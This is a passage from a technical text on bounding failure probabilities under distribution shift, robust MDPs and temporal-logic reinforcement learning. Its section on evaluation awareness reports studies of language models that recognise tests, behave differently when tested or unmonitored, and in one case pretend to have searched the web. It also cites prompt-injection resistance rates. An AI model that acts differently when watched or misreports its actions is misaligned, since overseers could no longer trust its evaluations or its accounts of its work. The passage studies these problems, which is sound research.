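A tester can improve precision by deliberately oversampling deletions and then giving each one less weight. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. For such rare failures, Williams and colleagues propose a similar method, which is to choose conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correct for the bias.

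Weighted conformal prediction applies the same correction to error margins. Conformal prediction uses past errors to choose a margin that the next error exceeds with probability at most ε. Suppose a car predicts where pedestrians will walk, and its predictions are off by more than half a metre 5% of the time in dry weather and 40% of the time in rain. If 10% of the records are from rain, the overall rate is 8.5%, so a margin of half a metre meets a limit of 10%. If half of all driving is in rain, the rate rises to 22.5%. The weighted method, which Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors introduced in 2019, gives each error in rain a weight of 5 and each error in dry weather a weight of 5/9, so it chooses a larger margin.

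The assumptions are the same as for importance weighting, and the guarantee is still an average over dry and rainy days. Estimated weights describe a slightly wrong distribution, and by the distance bound the probability of exceeding the margin rises by at most the distance between that distribution and the true one.

### Testing on recent use

A developer with records of recent use can often test on the recorded situations instead of using weights. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations.

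The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real technical environments. Changes in what users wrote would alone have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

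This suggests that conversations from one model are a reasonable reference distribution for its successor, at least within one product. The forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, but they were useful when rates changed. For the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts were right about the direction in 12 cases. Forecasts based on test prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused problems before were right in only 7. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

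OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average use. Such rates, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.1, can still show whether one model handles hard cases better than another.

### Allowing for an unknown shift

If the change is unknown, a designer can require the limit to hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of the reference distribution. With relative entropy r as the distance and a failure probability p in testing, the worst failure probability q is the larger solution of

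q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r.

For p = 10⁻⁴ and r = 0.01, q is about 3.8 × 10⁻³, or 38 times p. A distance of 0.01 is small by everyday standards, since an increase in rainy days from 10% to 14.5% reaches it. But in the worst case, the whole change goes toward making failures more likely, which a change in the weather alone could not do.

Such a guarantee assumes the real shift stays within the chosen distance, which test data alone cannot confirm. A designer could base the distance on past differences between sites or years. The 1% of untested situations would fall outside the set for any r, because their relative entropy from the test distribution is infinite.

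Shift-robust conformal prediction allows for uncertainty about how the distribution in use will differ from the one in testing by setting a stricter limit during calibration. For instance, if any situation may be up to twice as likely in use as in testing, choosing a margin that errors exceed at most 5% of the time in testing ensures that they exceed it at most 10% of the time in use.

### Operating limits and a monitor

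Another remedy is to limit the guarantee to stated conditions. The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, times of day or weather. The manufacturer then only has to limit the failure probability within those conditions. Outside them, the vehicle can perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre" to stop safely.

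This works only if a monitor detects when the vehicle leaves its limits. Suppose the untested 1% of situations lie outside the limits and the monitor detects 95% of them. If stopping is always safe, the total failure probability falls from 1.1 × 10⁻³ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. If stopping itself causes a failure 1% of the time, the total is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Both figures assume that the monitor is no more likely to miss situations in which the driving system fails than other situations outside the limits. If the system fails in all the situations that the monitor misses, perhaps because both rely on the same camera, the total is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ even if stopping is always safe.

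Some limits are also impossible to monitor. A car can measure rain, but it cannot reliably detect that a pedestrian is wearing clothes unlike any in its training data. Even within the limits, the mix of situations may change.

### Measuring again in use

The Commission's rules also provide for in-service safety data, so a manufacturer can re-estimate the failure probability after release. The manufacturer then needs no assumption about how use differs from testing, but must still assume that someone notices the failures, that the harm in the meantime is acceptable, and that the near future resembles the recent past. Every update to the system weakens the old evidence. Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat a program as new after each fix, because a bad fix could make it worse by any amount.

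A system can also adjust its error margin as it runs. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, widens the margin after each error that exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each one that doesn't. With a target of 1% and an adjustment rate of 0.01, between 0.9% and 1.1% of the first 100,000 predictions will have errors that exceed the margin, whatever the sequence of situations. This guarantee covers only the long-run frequency, so these errors may still cluster on rainy evenings. Because the method widens the margin only after an error has exceeded it, it is unsuitable for failures that must never happen twice.

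### Systems that change their own environment

Sometimes the distribution is not fixed, because people respond to the system. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of hard tasks and 0.01% of easy ones, and users give it hard tasks 10% of the time, so its failure probability is about 0.11%. The developer halves both failure rates and expects the probability to fall to about 0.055%. But users now trust the agent more and give it hard tasks 40% of the time, so its failure probability rises to about 0.20%.

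The developer can still state a probability for the distribution that arises once users have adapted. Juan Perdomo and co-authors studied this kind of stable point in their 2020 work on performative prediction. Repeatedly measuring and retraining the system leads to a stable point if people respond weakly enough to each change, but otherwise the process may never settle. A gradual release helps because the developer can measure the new mix of tasks before many people depend on the agent. If the developer cannot predict how users will respond, separate limits for hard and easy tasks remain meaningful because they don't depend on the mix.

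### Adversaries

An adversary chooses inputs because they cause failures. Ladkin and Littlewood note that an insider who knows how to switch on the maintenance mode could keep the software out of operation almost continually. The input combination that switches it on may be one in a billion among random inputs, but its rarity does not protect against someone who knows it.

A probability can still describe the system's success against a stated kind of attacker with a stated number of attempts. OpenAI reports some results for Astra in this form. In these tests, automated attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

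An average over single attempts is much less informative. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material from third parties. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.21%, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. In reality, an attacker who finds a text that always works needs only one attempt, while an attacker with poor ideas may never succeed. Even a result with a stated budget applies only to attackers like those in the test, so someone who invents a new method can do better.

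### Models that recognise a test

A language model may be able to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 2% of the rest. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests but also classifies 5% of ordinary conversations as tests, it will misbehave in about 0.12% of tests and 1.9% of ordinary conversations.

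These recognition rates are realistic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and classify each as a test or real use. It recognized 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from six groups of conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The difference between the two rates is a lower limit on the total variation distance between the tests and real use. That distance is therefore at least 0.93, which makes the distance bound too loose to be useful. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the conversations that OpenAI simulated from real ones as tests, which is close to the rate for real conversations, but a better classifier might still find a difference.

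*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413) or real use (333). Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers in favour of "test". The probability that a test transcript scored higher than a real one was 0.76 for the weakest models and 0.89 for the best, Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 0.5. Part of the difference in scores between transcripts was unrelated to testing, because the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use.

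This shows what models can recognise when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 that same year because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests.

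A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that each had a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from real ones, although at least 93.9% of outputs contained nothing that suggested awareness. The pattern may partly reflect differences in topic and style, since the real prompts were ordinary chats and the test prompts came from benchmarks.

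It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering a model's internal awareness of tests changed how often it complied with harmful requests. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, cooperation with misuse rose modestly and most other results changed little, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and co-authors in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and a 2026 study by Knecht and co-authors in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a tester cannot apply a standard correction.

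A probability measured in tests is still valid for the test distribution. To extend it to real use, a tester can make the tests harder to recognise, as OpenAI's simulation does, or suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Hua and co-authors that suppressed this awareness in a model trained to behave differently in tests, and the model then behaved as it did with real users. If the model's belief about whether it is being tested can be measured, a designer could also group conversations by that belief and apply the limit separately to those in which the model does not think it is in a test.

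A model may also distinguish between monitored and unmonitored conversations in real use, so measuring failures there may not avoid the problem. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), an OpenAI study, found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. It warns that a model might behave well only where it expects monitoring, and might conclude that a conversation with sensitive data is less likely to be recorded. An estimate from recorded conversations would then miss those where failure is most likely.

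## Requirements under an uncertain model of the environment

When an engineer has only estimates of the transition probabilities, a requirement such as "success with probability at least 0.985" is ambiguous, because models that fit the data can give different probabilities of success.

Suppose a system attempts a task, and each attempt fails permanently with probability f, leads to a retry with probability 0.01, and otherwise succeeds. The probability x of eventual success satisfies x = (0.99 − f) + 0.01x, so x = 1 − f/0.99. If the engineer knows only that f lies between 0.005 and 0.02, x lies between 0.980 and 0.995.

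### Three readings of one threshold

Under the worst-case reading, the threshold must hold for every model in an uncertainty set. The system fails this test, because x could be as low as 0.980.

The other readings need a posterior, which combines the engineer's earlier beliefs with the data into a probability distribution over models. The average reading requires the mean of x over the posterior to be at least 0.985. The posterior-probability reading requires a high enough posterior probability, say 95%, that x is at least 0.985.

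The table compares two posteriors. In the first, every value of f from 0.005 to 0.02 is equally likely. In the second, f is 0.005 with probability 96%, but there is a 4% chance of a defect that makes half of all attempts fail.

| Reading | Evenly spread f | Possible defect |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.980, not met | 0.495, not met |
| Average | 0.987, met | 0.975, not met |
| At least 95% sure | 66% sure, not met | 96% sure, met |

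The average reading suits someone who will use one system once. It suits an operator with a thousand copies less well, because either all the copies have the defect or none do, as with robot sensors from one batch. The worst-case reading needs no posterior, but its result depends on which models the engineer includes in the set. If the set leaves out 1% of the posterior, every model inside it can meet the requirement with probability 0.985 while the average over the whole posterior is only about 0.975.

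Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) illustrate the posterior-probability reading in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* with a drone flying in uncertain weather. Historical records give a distribution over weather conditions, and the operator asks how likely it is that the drone can fly safely on a random day. The answer depends on whether the operator sees the weather before choosing a policy. Suppose 80% of days are calm and the rest are windy. A high route succeeds with probability 0.999 on calm days and 0.90 on windy days, while a low route succeeds with probability 0.97 on calm days and 0.99 on windy days. If the required success probability is 0.985, an operator who sees the weather first can meet it every day, but one who must choose a single route in advance can meet it on at most 80% of days.

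### Interval and robust MDPs

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. An imagined adversary, called nature, picks probabilities within the bounds that add up to 1. In a robust MDP, nature can pick from any specified set of transition probabilities. The environment's choices in an ordinary MDP are the extreme case, in which the engineer knows nothing about their probabilities.

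For the probability of reaching a target, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of min over P of Σ P(s′) V(s′).

V(s) is the highest probability of success that the system can guarantee from state s. The system picks the action a, and the minimum is over the distributions P allowed for that state and action. Robust value iteration applies this equation repeatedly, as ordinary value iteration applies the version without the minimum.

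The minimum is easy to find with intervals. The program gives each next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the lowest-value state. In the example, the bounds are 0.005 to 0.02 for failure, exactly 0.01 for a retry and 0.97 to 0.985 for success. The lower bounds add up to 0.985, and the remaining 0.015 all goes to failure. The equation becomes x = 0.97 + 0.01x, which gives x = 0.980. Reversing the order gives the best case, 0.995.

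These methods usually assume that each transition is either possible in every model or impossible in every model. Without this assumption, a tiny change in one probability can completely change the result. For example, if a system retries with a probability between 0.9 and 1 and otherwise succeeds, it eventually succeeds with probability 1 when the retry probability is even slightly below 1, but with probability 0 when it is exactly 1. Engineers cannot tell from data alone whether an unobserved transition is possible, so they need another source of knowledge about the system.

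### An environment that is fixed or keeps changing

An unknown probability may stay the same throughout a run, or it may vary. In *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the presence of Uncertainties*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha give the example of an internet router. The rate at which it sends packets depends on its security settings, which are fixed but may be unknown to the modeller. The rate at which packets arrive depends on traffic and can change at any moment. The model should therefore keep the sending rate constant throughout a run but allow the arrival rate to change at every step.

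Both assumptions give the same worst-case probability of eventually reaching a target. *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains* (Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska, 2013) proves this for Markov chains whose transition probabilities are given as intervals. In each state, the worst choice of probabilities does not depend on what happened before, so letting the probabilities change between visits does not make the worst case any worse. The range from 0.980 to 0.995 is therefore correct under either assumption.

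When a requirement has a deadline, the worst-case probability of meeting it can depend on whether an uncertain transition probability is fixed or can change over time. Suppose a robot has three minutes to reach another floor. In each minute it waits with probability 0.5, gets the lift with probability p, and otherwise takes the stairs. The lift then takes one minute but breaks down half the time, and the stairs always take two. We know only that p is between 0.1 and 0.4. If p is fixed, the robot arrives in time with probability 0.5 − 0.25p, which is at least 0.40. If p can change each minute, the worst case is 0.4 in the first minute, when the stairs would still be fast enough, and 0.1 in the second, when only the lift would be. The probability of arriving in time then falls to 0.325.

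The answers can also differ if a formula contains two or more probability thresholds, as Sen and colleagues point out. Suppose a parcel arrives at door A with probability p, between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise at door B. The formula is

P≥0.5 [next A] or P≥0.5 [next B].

For any fixed p, one side of the formula is true. If p can take a different value for each side, the program evaluates each side at its own worst case, gets 0.3 both times, and reports that the formula is false.

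### Rectangularity and parametric models

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. This lets the robust Bellman equation treat one state at a time, but it ignores any dependence between the unknown probabilities across states and actions.

Suppose a drone completes its outward flight only if the wind blows east, which has probability p, and its return flight only if the wind has turned west by then, which has probability 1 − p. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, the drone completes both flights with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. In a rectangular model, p can differ between the two flights, so the worst case is p = 0.4 on the way out and p = 0.6 on the way back, which gives a lower bound of 0.16. This bound is safe, but relying on it would mean wrongly rejecting the drone if the required probability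 were 0.2.

Dropping the rectangularity assumption makes the computation much harder. For discounted rewards and convex uncertainty sets, Suilen and colleagues list policy evaluation as polynomial with rectangularity and NP-hard without it. A compromise is to link the unknowns of different actions in the same state but not those of different states. In the survey's example, a system has two actions that lead to a reward of 50 or 100, and any change in the probabilities that makes one action better makes the other worse. If nature sees the action before choosing the probabilities, it can hold the average reward to 55. If nature cannot see the action first, the system can guarantee an average of 75 by choosing between the actions with a fair coin. Robust policies may therefore need randomness even where policies for ordinary MDPs do not.

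A parametric MDP keeps the connections between transition probabilities by labelling transitions with expressions such as p and 1 − p. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2024) note that this structure helps to avoid overly conservative models. Engineers can also use a parametric model to find the parameter values that would satisfy a requirement. In the example of repeated attempts, the threshold of 0.985 is met exactly when f is at most 0.01485, a limit that someone could use when buying a component. Most methods for this problem handle only a few parameters, but *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one based on convex optimisation that handles thousands.

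Sometimes the engineer can list the possible environments, such as one where a sensor works and one where it is defective. A multi-environment MDP contains one transition model for each environment, and the choice among them is fixed at the start of the run. The best policy may depend on the history of the run, because early events can reveal which environment the system is in. A rectangular model of the same problem does not account for the benefit of learning this.

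### Checking PCTL against every model

*Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) extended PCTL checking to rectangular robust MDPs. In this extension, a probability threshold must hold for every policy and every choice of transition probabilities the model allows, and these probabilities may change at each step.

For PCTL without step limits, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the model and of the formula. The best previous bound for interval models was co-NP, a class that includes problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. With a limit of k steps, the running time also grows in proportion to k. For an ordinary Markov chain, repeatedly squaring the transition matrix avoids this linear growth, but this doesn't work if nature can change the matrix at every step.

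The algorithm builds on the linear program for ordinary MDPs, which has one constraint per state and action. Nature's choices would turn each of these into infinitely many constraints, one for each allowed distribution. Puggelli and colleagues reduce them to a small number using duality, which turns a maximisation into an equivalent minimisation. Chen and colleagues also obtained a polynomial algorithm for interval Markov chains, by a different method. They show that the problem is probably much harder if nature has to choose once, because a fast algorithm for full PCTL would then also compare sums of square roots quickly. Whether that comparison problem is in NP has been an open question since 1976.

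Intervals also let every probability take its worst value at once, limited only by the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, even when the data make that combination unlikely. The algorithm therefore accepts other convex sets, such as the set of all distributions that fit the observed counts reasonably well.

Puggelli and colleagues tested the method on a protocol in which four processes toss coins to agree on a value. A parameter R controls how long they go on before deciding. With fair coins, a larger R raises the minimum probability that all four processes settle on a given value, towards a limit of 0.5. But if one process's coin can be biased by 1%, this probability soon falls as R grows, and with a bias of up to 15% it quickly drops to zero. A designer who assumed fair coins would increase R and make the protocol more vulnerable. In a second protocol, which assigns network addresses,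 uncertainty raised the maximum probability of missing a deadline by a factor of up to about 15.

On a model with 1.26 million states and transitions, the robust check took 22 minutes, while an ordinary check in PRISM, on the model without uncertainty, took 34. On a model with 14.2 million, the robust check did not finish within an hour, while PRISM took 31 minutes. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) gives a way to reduce the size of such uncertain models by merging states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas. The merging takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of uncertain branches from a state, which is often small in practice.

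### When the requirement is neither met nor refuted

The range from 0.980 to 0.995 contains the threshold of 0.985, so some models in the set meet the requirement and others do not. A robust checker that returns only "false" does not show this. It should also compute the best case, because a system whose best case is below the threshold needs a new design, while this one may only need more data.

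The engineer has to show that f is at most 0.01485. If f is 0.01, roughly 2,300 attempts should be enough for 99% confidence. If f is 0.0145, the same method needs over 600,000 attempts, and changing the system will probably be cheaper.

In a larger model, the engineer also has to decide which probability to measure. Badings (2025) uses partial derivatives to find the parameters that affect the result most, so that learning takes less data. In the example, the derivatives of x at the middle of the range are about −1.01 for the failure probability and −0.013 for the retry probability, so x is about 80 times as sensitive to the failure probability. Here the same attempts provide data on both, but if each required separate experiments, nearly all the effort should go into measuring that probability.

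A different policy might also meet the requirement. If the system can begin with the slow action from the earlier PCTL example, which succeeds with probability 0.60 and otherwise leads to a retry, the worst case rises to 0.992. Even if the slow action succeeds only half the time, the worst case is 0.990. In both cases the system meets the threshold for every f in the range, without further data on f.

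Until one of these steps succeeds, the engineer should treat the requirement as unmet. Switching to the average reading would produce a pass, but only because the engineer chose that reading after seeing the result.

### Distributionally robust chance constraints

Chance constraints usually assume a particular distribution, such as the normal distribution of the corridor robot's position. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for every distribution in a set.

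A moment set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance. By Cantelli's inequality, a variable exceeds its mean by k or more standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to ε gives the margin

k = √((1 − ε)/ε).

Giuseppe Calafiore and Laurent El Ghaoui showed in 2006 that the robust version of a linear chance constraint has the same form as the normal one, with this k in place of z. A solver can therefore handle it just as easily. The margins, in standard deviations, are much larger:

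| ε | Normal | Symmetric with one peak | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.11 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.71 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14.9 | 31.6 |

With a standard deviation of 0.1 m and ε = 1%, the corridor robot must plan to stay within 0.005 m of the centre line, instead of within 0.767 m. With ε = 0.1%, it needs a margin of 3.16 m, so no plan is possible.

The distribution that requires the 1% margin is an unusual one, in which the robot is 9.95 standard deviations to the right on 1% of trips and a tenth of a standard deviation to the left on the rest. An engineer who can rule out such behaviour can use the smaller margins in the middle column. The mean and variance are also estimates, and errors in them require an additional margin.

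A Wasserstein set contains all distributions within a chosen distance r of the recorded data. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a tester has 1,000 recorded positions and sets r to 1 mm. The positions can then move by a total of one metre. Violations are most frequent when the positions nearest the wall are moved into it. If the ten nearest are 10 cm from the wall on average, moving all ten that far uses the whole metre and gives a violation probability of 1%.

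In general, the constraint holds if the fraction ε of positions closest to the wall is, on average, at least r/ε away from it. For ε = 0.1%, the same r of 1 mm requires an average distance of one metre. Small failure probabilities need large distances here too, because in the worst case the whole error is concentrated on a few runs.

Unlike a set based on relative entropy, a Wasserstein set includes unrecorded outcomes that are near recorded ones. The tester still has to choose the radius r. When the data have many dimensions, the radius needed to include the true distribution with high confidence shrinks very slowly as the amount of data grows.

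### How model error accumulates

A small error in each transition can become a large one over a whole run. Suppose that, from every state, the true distribution of the next state differs from the model's by a total variation distance of at most η. Imagine the real system and the model running side by side from the same state. As long as they agree, one can pair their random choices so that they move to different states with probability at most η. By Boole's inequality, they separate at some point in H steps with probability at most Hη. If they never separate, an event occurs in both or in neither. The probability of any event over H steps therefore differs between the model and reality by at most

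Hη.

With η = 10⁻⁴ and H = 1,000, the difference can be as large as 0.1. If a system's failure probability must stay below ε = 10⁻³, a model checker could compute a probability of zero when the true probability is a hundred times the limit. A model that omits a failure with probability 10⁻⁴ at every step comes close to this, since the true probability over the run is then 9.5%. Keeping the model's contribution below half of ε requires η to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. Even an error of 10⁻⁴ is hard to achieve, because estimating the bias of a fair coin to that standard error takes 25 million tosses.

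The bound is often too pessimistic because it assumes that every transition the model gets wrong leads to failure. If the possible next states differ in their probability of later failure by at most 0.01, the bound shrinks to 0.01 × Hη, or 10⁻³ in this example. A controller that recovers from small disturbances therefore makes a requirement less sensitive to errors in the model. This improvement disappears if the model is wrong about the probability of immediate failure.

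Robust value iteration takes these differences into account automatically, because nature gains nothing by moving probability between states with the same value.

### Learning the uncertainty set from data

An engineer can obtain the intervals from recorded transitions. Suilen and colleagues describe methods that compute a confidence interval for every transition probability. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true probabilities. A policy that meets the requirement for every model inside the intervals then meets it in reality with confidence at least 1 − δ. The intervals have to share δ, which widens each one, but the widths grow slowly with the number of intervals. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 observations give a single probability a margin of about 0.016 at 99% confidence. If a thousand intervals share the same 1%, each margin grows to about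 0.025.

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare events, because its margin is the same for a probability of 0.01 as for one of 0.5. In the example of repeated attempts with a true f of 0.01, the inequality would require about 98,000 attempts, whereas a method suited to small probabilities requires a few thousand.

Intervals also protect a planner from overestimating the success probability of the policy it selects from many candidates. Suppose 100 policies each succeed with probability 0.98, and the planner's independent estimates have a standard error of 0.005. The highest estimate will be about 0.9925 on average, so the planner will probably select a policy that seems to exceed 0.985, although none does. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, the worst-case success probability computed from them is a valid lower bound for every policy, including the one the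 planner selects.

While a system is still learning, it can use the best case in the set instead of the worst, so that it tries actions that might be good. The resulting data either confirm that they are good or narrow the intervals. Exploring this way is reasonable in a simulator but dangerous where a bad action does real harm. In safe policy improvement, the system cannot collect new data. It has only the records of an earlier policy, and looks for a new one that it can show to be better with high confidence. Where there are few records, the set is wide, so the new policy tends to stay close to the old one.

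If the uncertainty is a distribution over parameters, as with the drone's weather, the engineer can sample parameter values and check each resulting model. Badings uses such samples to give guarantees without assuming a shape for the distribution. For example, if the drone can meet its requirement on each of 1,000 independently sampled days, we can be 99% confident that it can do so on at least 99.5% of days. This assumes that the operator can choose a policy after seeing the day's weather, and that the model is correct once the weather is known.

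### The demand for a world model

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and co-authors proposed in 2024 that developers aim for "guaranteed safe AI". A developer would need a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings (the world model), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof could bound the probability of unacceptable effects rather than rule them out. The world model could also include uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to, much as a robust MDP does.

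The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation the model allows, while tests cover only the situations that testers try. A proof also makes the assumptions explicit, so others can examine them.

Andrew Dickson objected later that year that a proof is about a system of symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. He argued that no adequate model exists for many of the threats that worry people most, such as the effects of a new molecule on the human body, and that nobody could collect the detailed data such a model would need.

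Much of this disagreement is about how accurate a world model has to be. The model only has to include what actually happens among the possibilities it allows, not predict it. An engineer who is unsure how strongly a valve leaks can use a wide interval, and the proof may still succeed. This seems achievable for a machine with known physics and few ways to fail, but it is much harder for an agent that writes to people over 1,000 steps. A precise model would need a per-step error below one in a million to support a limit of 10⁻³, unless most errors were harmless, and nobody can predict human replies that well. A model that allows any human reply would be correct, but some replies might lead the agent to cause harm, so the guaranteed probability of safety could be close to zero.

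Developers can make the problem easier by restricting what the agent can do. If the agent cannot send money without approval from a separate program, a proof about unauthorised payments needs an accurate model of that program and its surroundings, but hardly any model of the people who write to the agent. The proof would not cover cases where the agent persuades someone else to make the payment.

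## Training a policy to satisfy a temporal-logic requirement

Robust planning needs at least a range for each transition probability, and for many systems these ranges are unknown. A designer can then use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually changes its policy to increase the expected total reward. If the requirement is a temporal-logic formula, the designer needs to define rewards so that the policy with the highest expected total is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

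### From a formula to a product MDP

An LTL formula describes a whole run, but rewards arrive step by step. Designers connect the two with an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time and changes state according to what is true at that step, such as "the robot is in office 1". A Büchi automaton has some accepting states, and it accepts a run if the run takes it through at least one of them infinitely often. For "always eventually office 1 and always eventually office 2", Manganaris and colleagues give an automaton with three states. It moves around a cycle as the robot visits the offices and reaches its accepting state once per cycle.

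The right action depends on which office the robot must visit next, and the robot's position doesn't show this. The designer therefore pairs every state of the environment with every state of the automaton. In this product MDP, an action moves the robot with the usual probabilities, and the automaton updates by its own rules. A building with 20 positions and an automaton with three states give 60 product states. A policy that depends only on the current product state can achieve the highest possible satisfaction probability, because the automaton's state records all the history the policy needs. The designer trains the policy to maximise the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often.

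### Limit-deterministic automata

An automaton is deterministic if its current state and reading determine its next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. One example is "eventually always charging", which requires the robot to stay on its charger forever from some point on. A deterministic Büchi automaton for this formula would have to reach an accepting state once the robot had charged for long enough. The robot could then leave briefly, come back, and charge until the automaton reached an accepting state again. If the robot repeated this forever, the automaton would accept the run even though the robot never stayed on its charger for good.

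A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids the problem by allowing a jump. For this formula it has three states:

- "waiting", where it can remain whatever the robot does, and from which it may jump to "settled" at any time;
- "settled", the accepting state, where it remains as long as the robot is charging;
- "failed", which it enters from "settled" if the robot stops charging, and never leaves.

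After the jump, the automaton is deterministic. In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action the policy can take, which changes only the automaton's state. Suppose a robot slides off the charger with probability 0.1 in the first step after docking, and otherwise stays on forever. A policy that jumps immediately after docking fails in 10% of runs in the product, even if the robot docks again and stays, but a policy that jumps one step later never fails.

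A run that succeeds in the product always satisfies the formula. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) relies on an earlier result that, for suitable automata of this type, some policy in the product also achieves the highest satisfaction probability possible in the original environment. This does not hold for every nondeterministic automaton, because the right choice of next automaton state may depend on a later random outcome, and a policy can use only past information.

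Earlier methods used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, one "good" and one "bad". It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, good transitions occur infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and co-authors proposed choosing one pair, rewarding its good transitions and penalising its bad ones.

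Hahn and colleagues show how this can go wrong on a square of four cells. The robot starts in one corner and must settle in either neighbouring cell without ever entering the opposite corner. It can rest or move, and a move takes it to each neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. The best policy, moving once and then resting, always succeeds. But each Rabin pair covers only one of the two good cells. A robot that lands in the unrewarded one keeps moving, and it is equally likely to enter the forbidden corner or return to the start. Its probability of success x therefore satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × x, which gives x = 2/3.

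Rabin automata can also be much larger than limit-deterministic automata. Their size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019). The size of limit-deterministic automata is only singly exponential if no "until" appears inside an "always". For other formulas, the two types have nearly the same size.

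### Rewards that count visits

The obvious reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state. Hahn and colleagues point out that this measures how often the visits happen, whereas the formula only requires that they never stop. Suppose a steady policy visits an accepting state at every tenth step forever. A gambling policy has a 0.5 probability of visiting one at every step forever and a 0.5 probability of never visiting one. The steady policy always satisfies the formula, but its average reward is 0.1 per step, compared with 0.5 for the gambling policy.

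Hahn and colleagues solve this by adding a final state to the product. Each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is just below 1, and the system receives a reward only in the final state. A run with k accepting transitions reaches the final state with probability 1 − ζ^k, so a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however far apart they are.

A policy's score is thus its probability of reaching the final state. This can exceed its probability of satisfying the formula if some runs pass accepting transitions before they fail. Suppose policy A satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and passes no accepting transitions in the other runs, so it scores 0.9. Policy B first passes 20 accepting transitions and then satisfies the formula with probability 0.5. With ζ = 0.9, B scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.94, so training would select B. With ζ = 0.99, B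 scores about 0.59, so training would select A.

Hahn and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest score also has the highest satisfaction probability if

(1 − ζ) × f < d.

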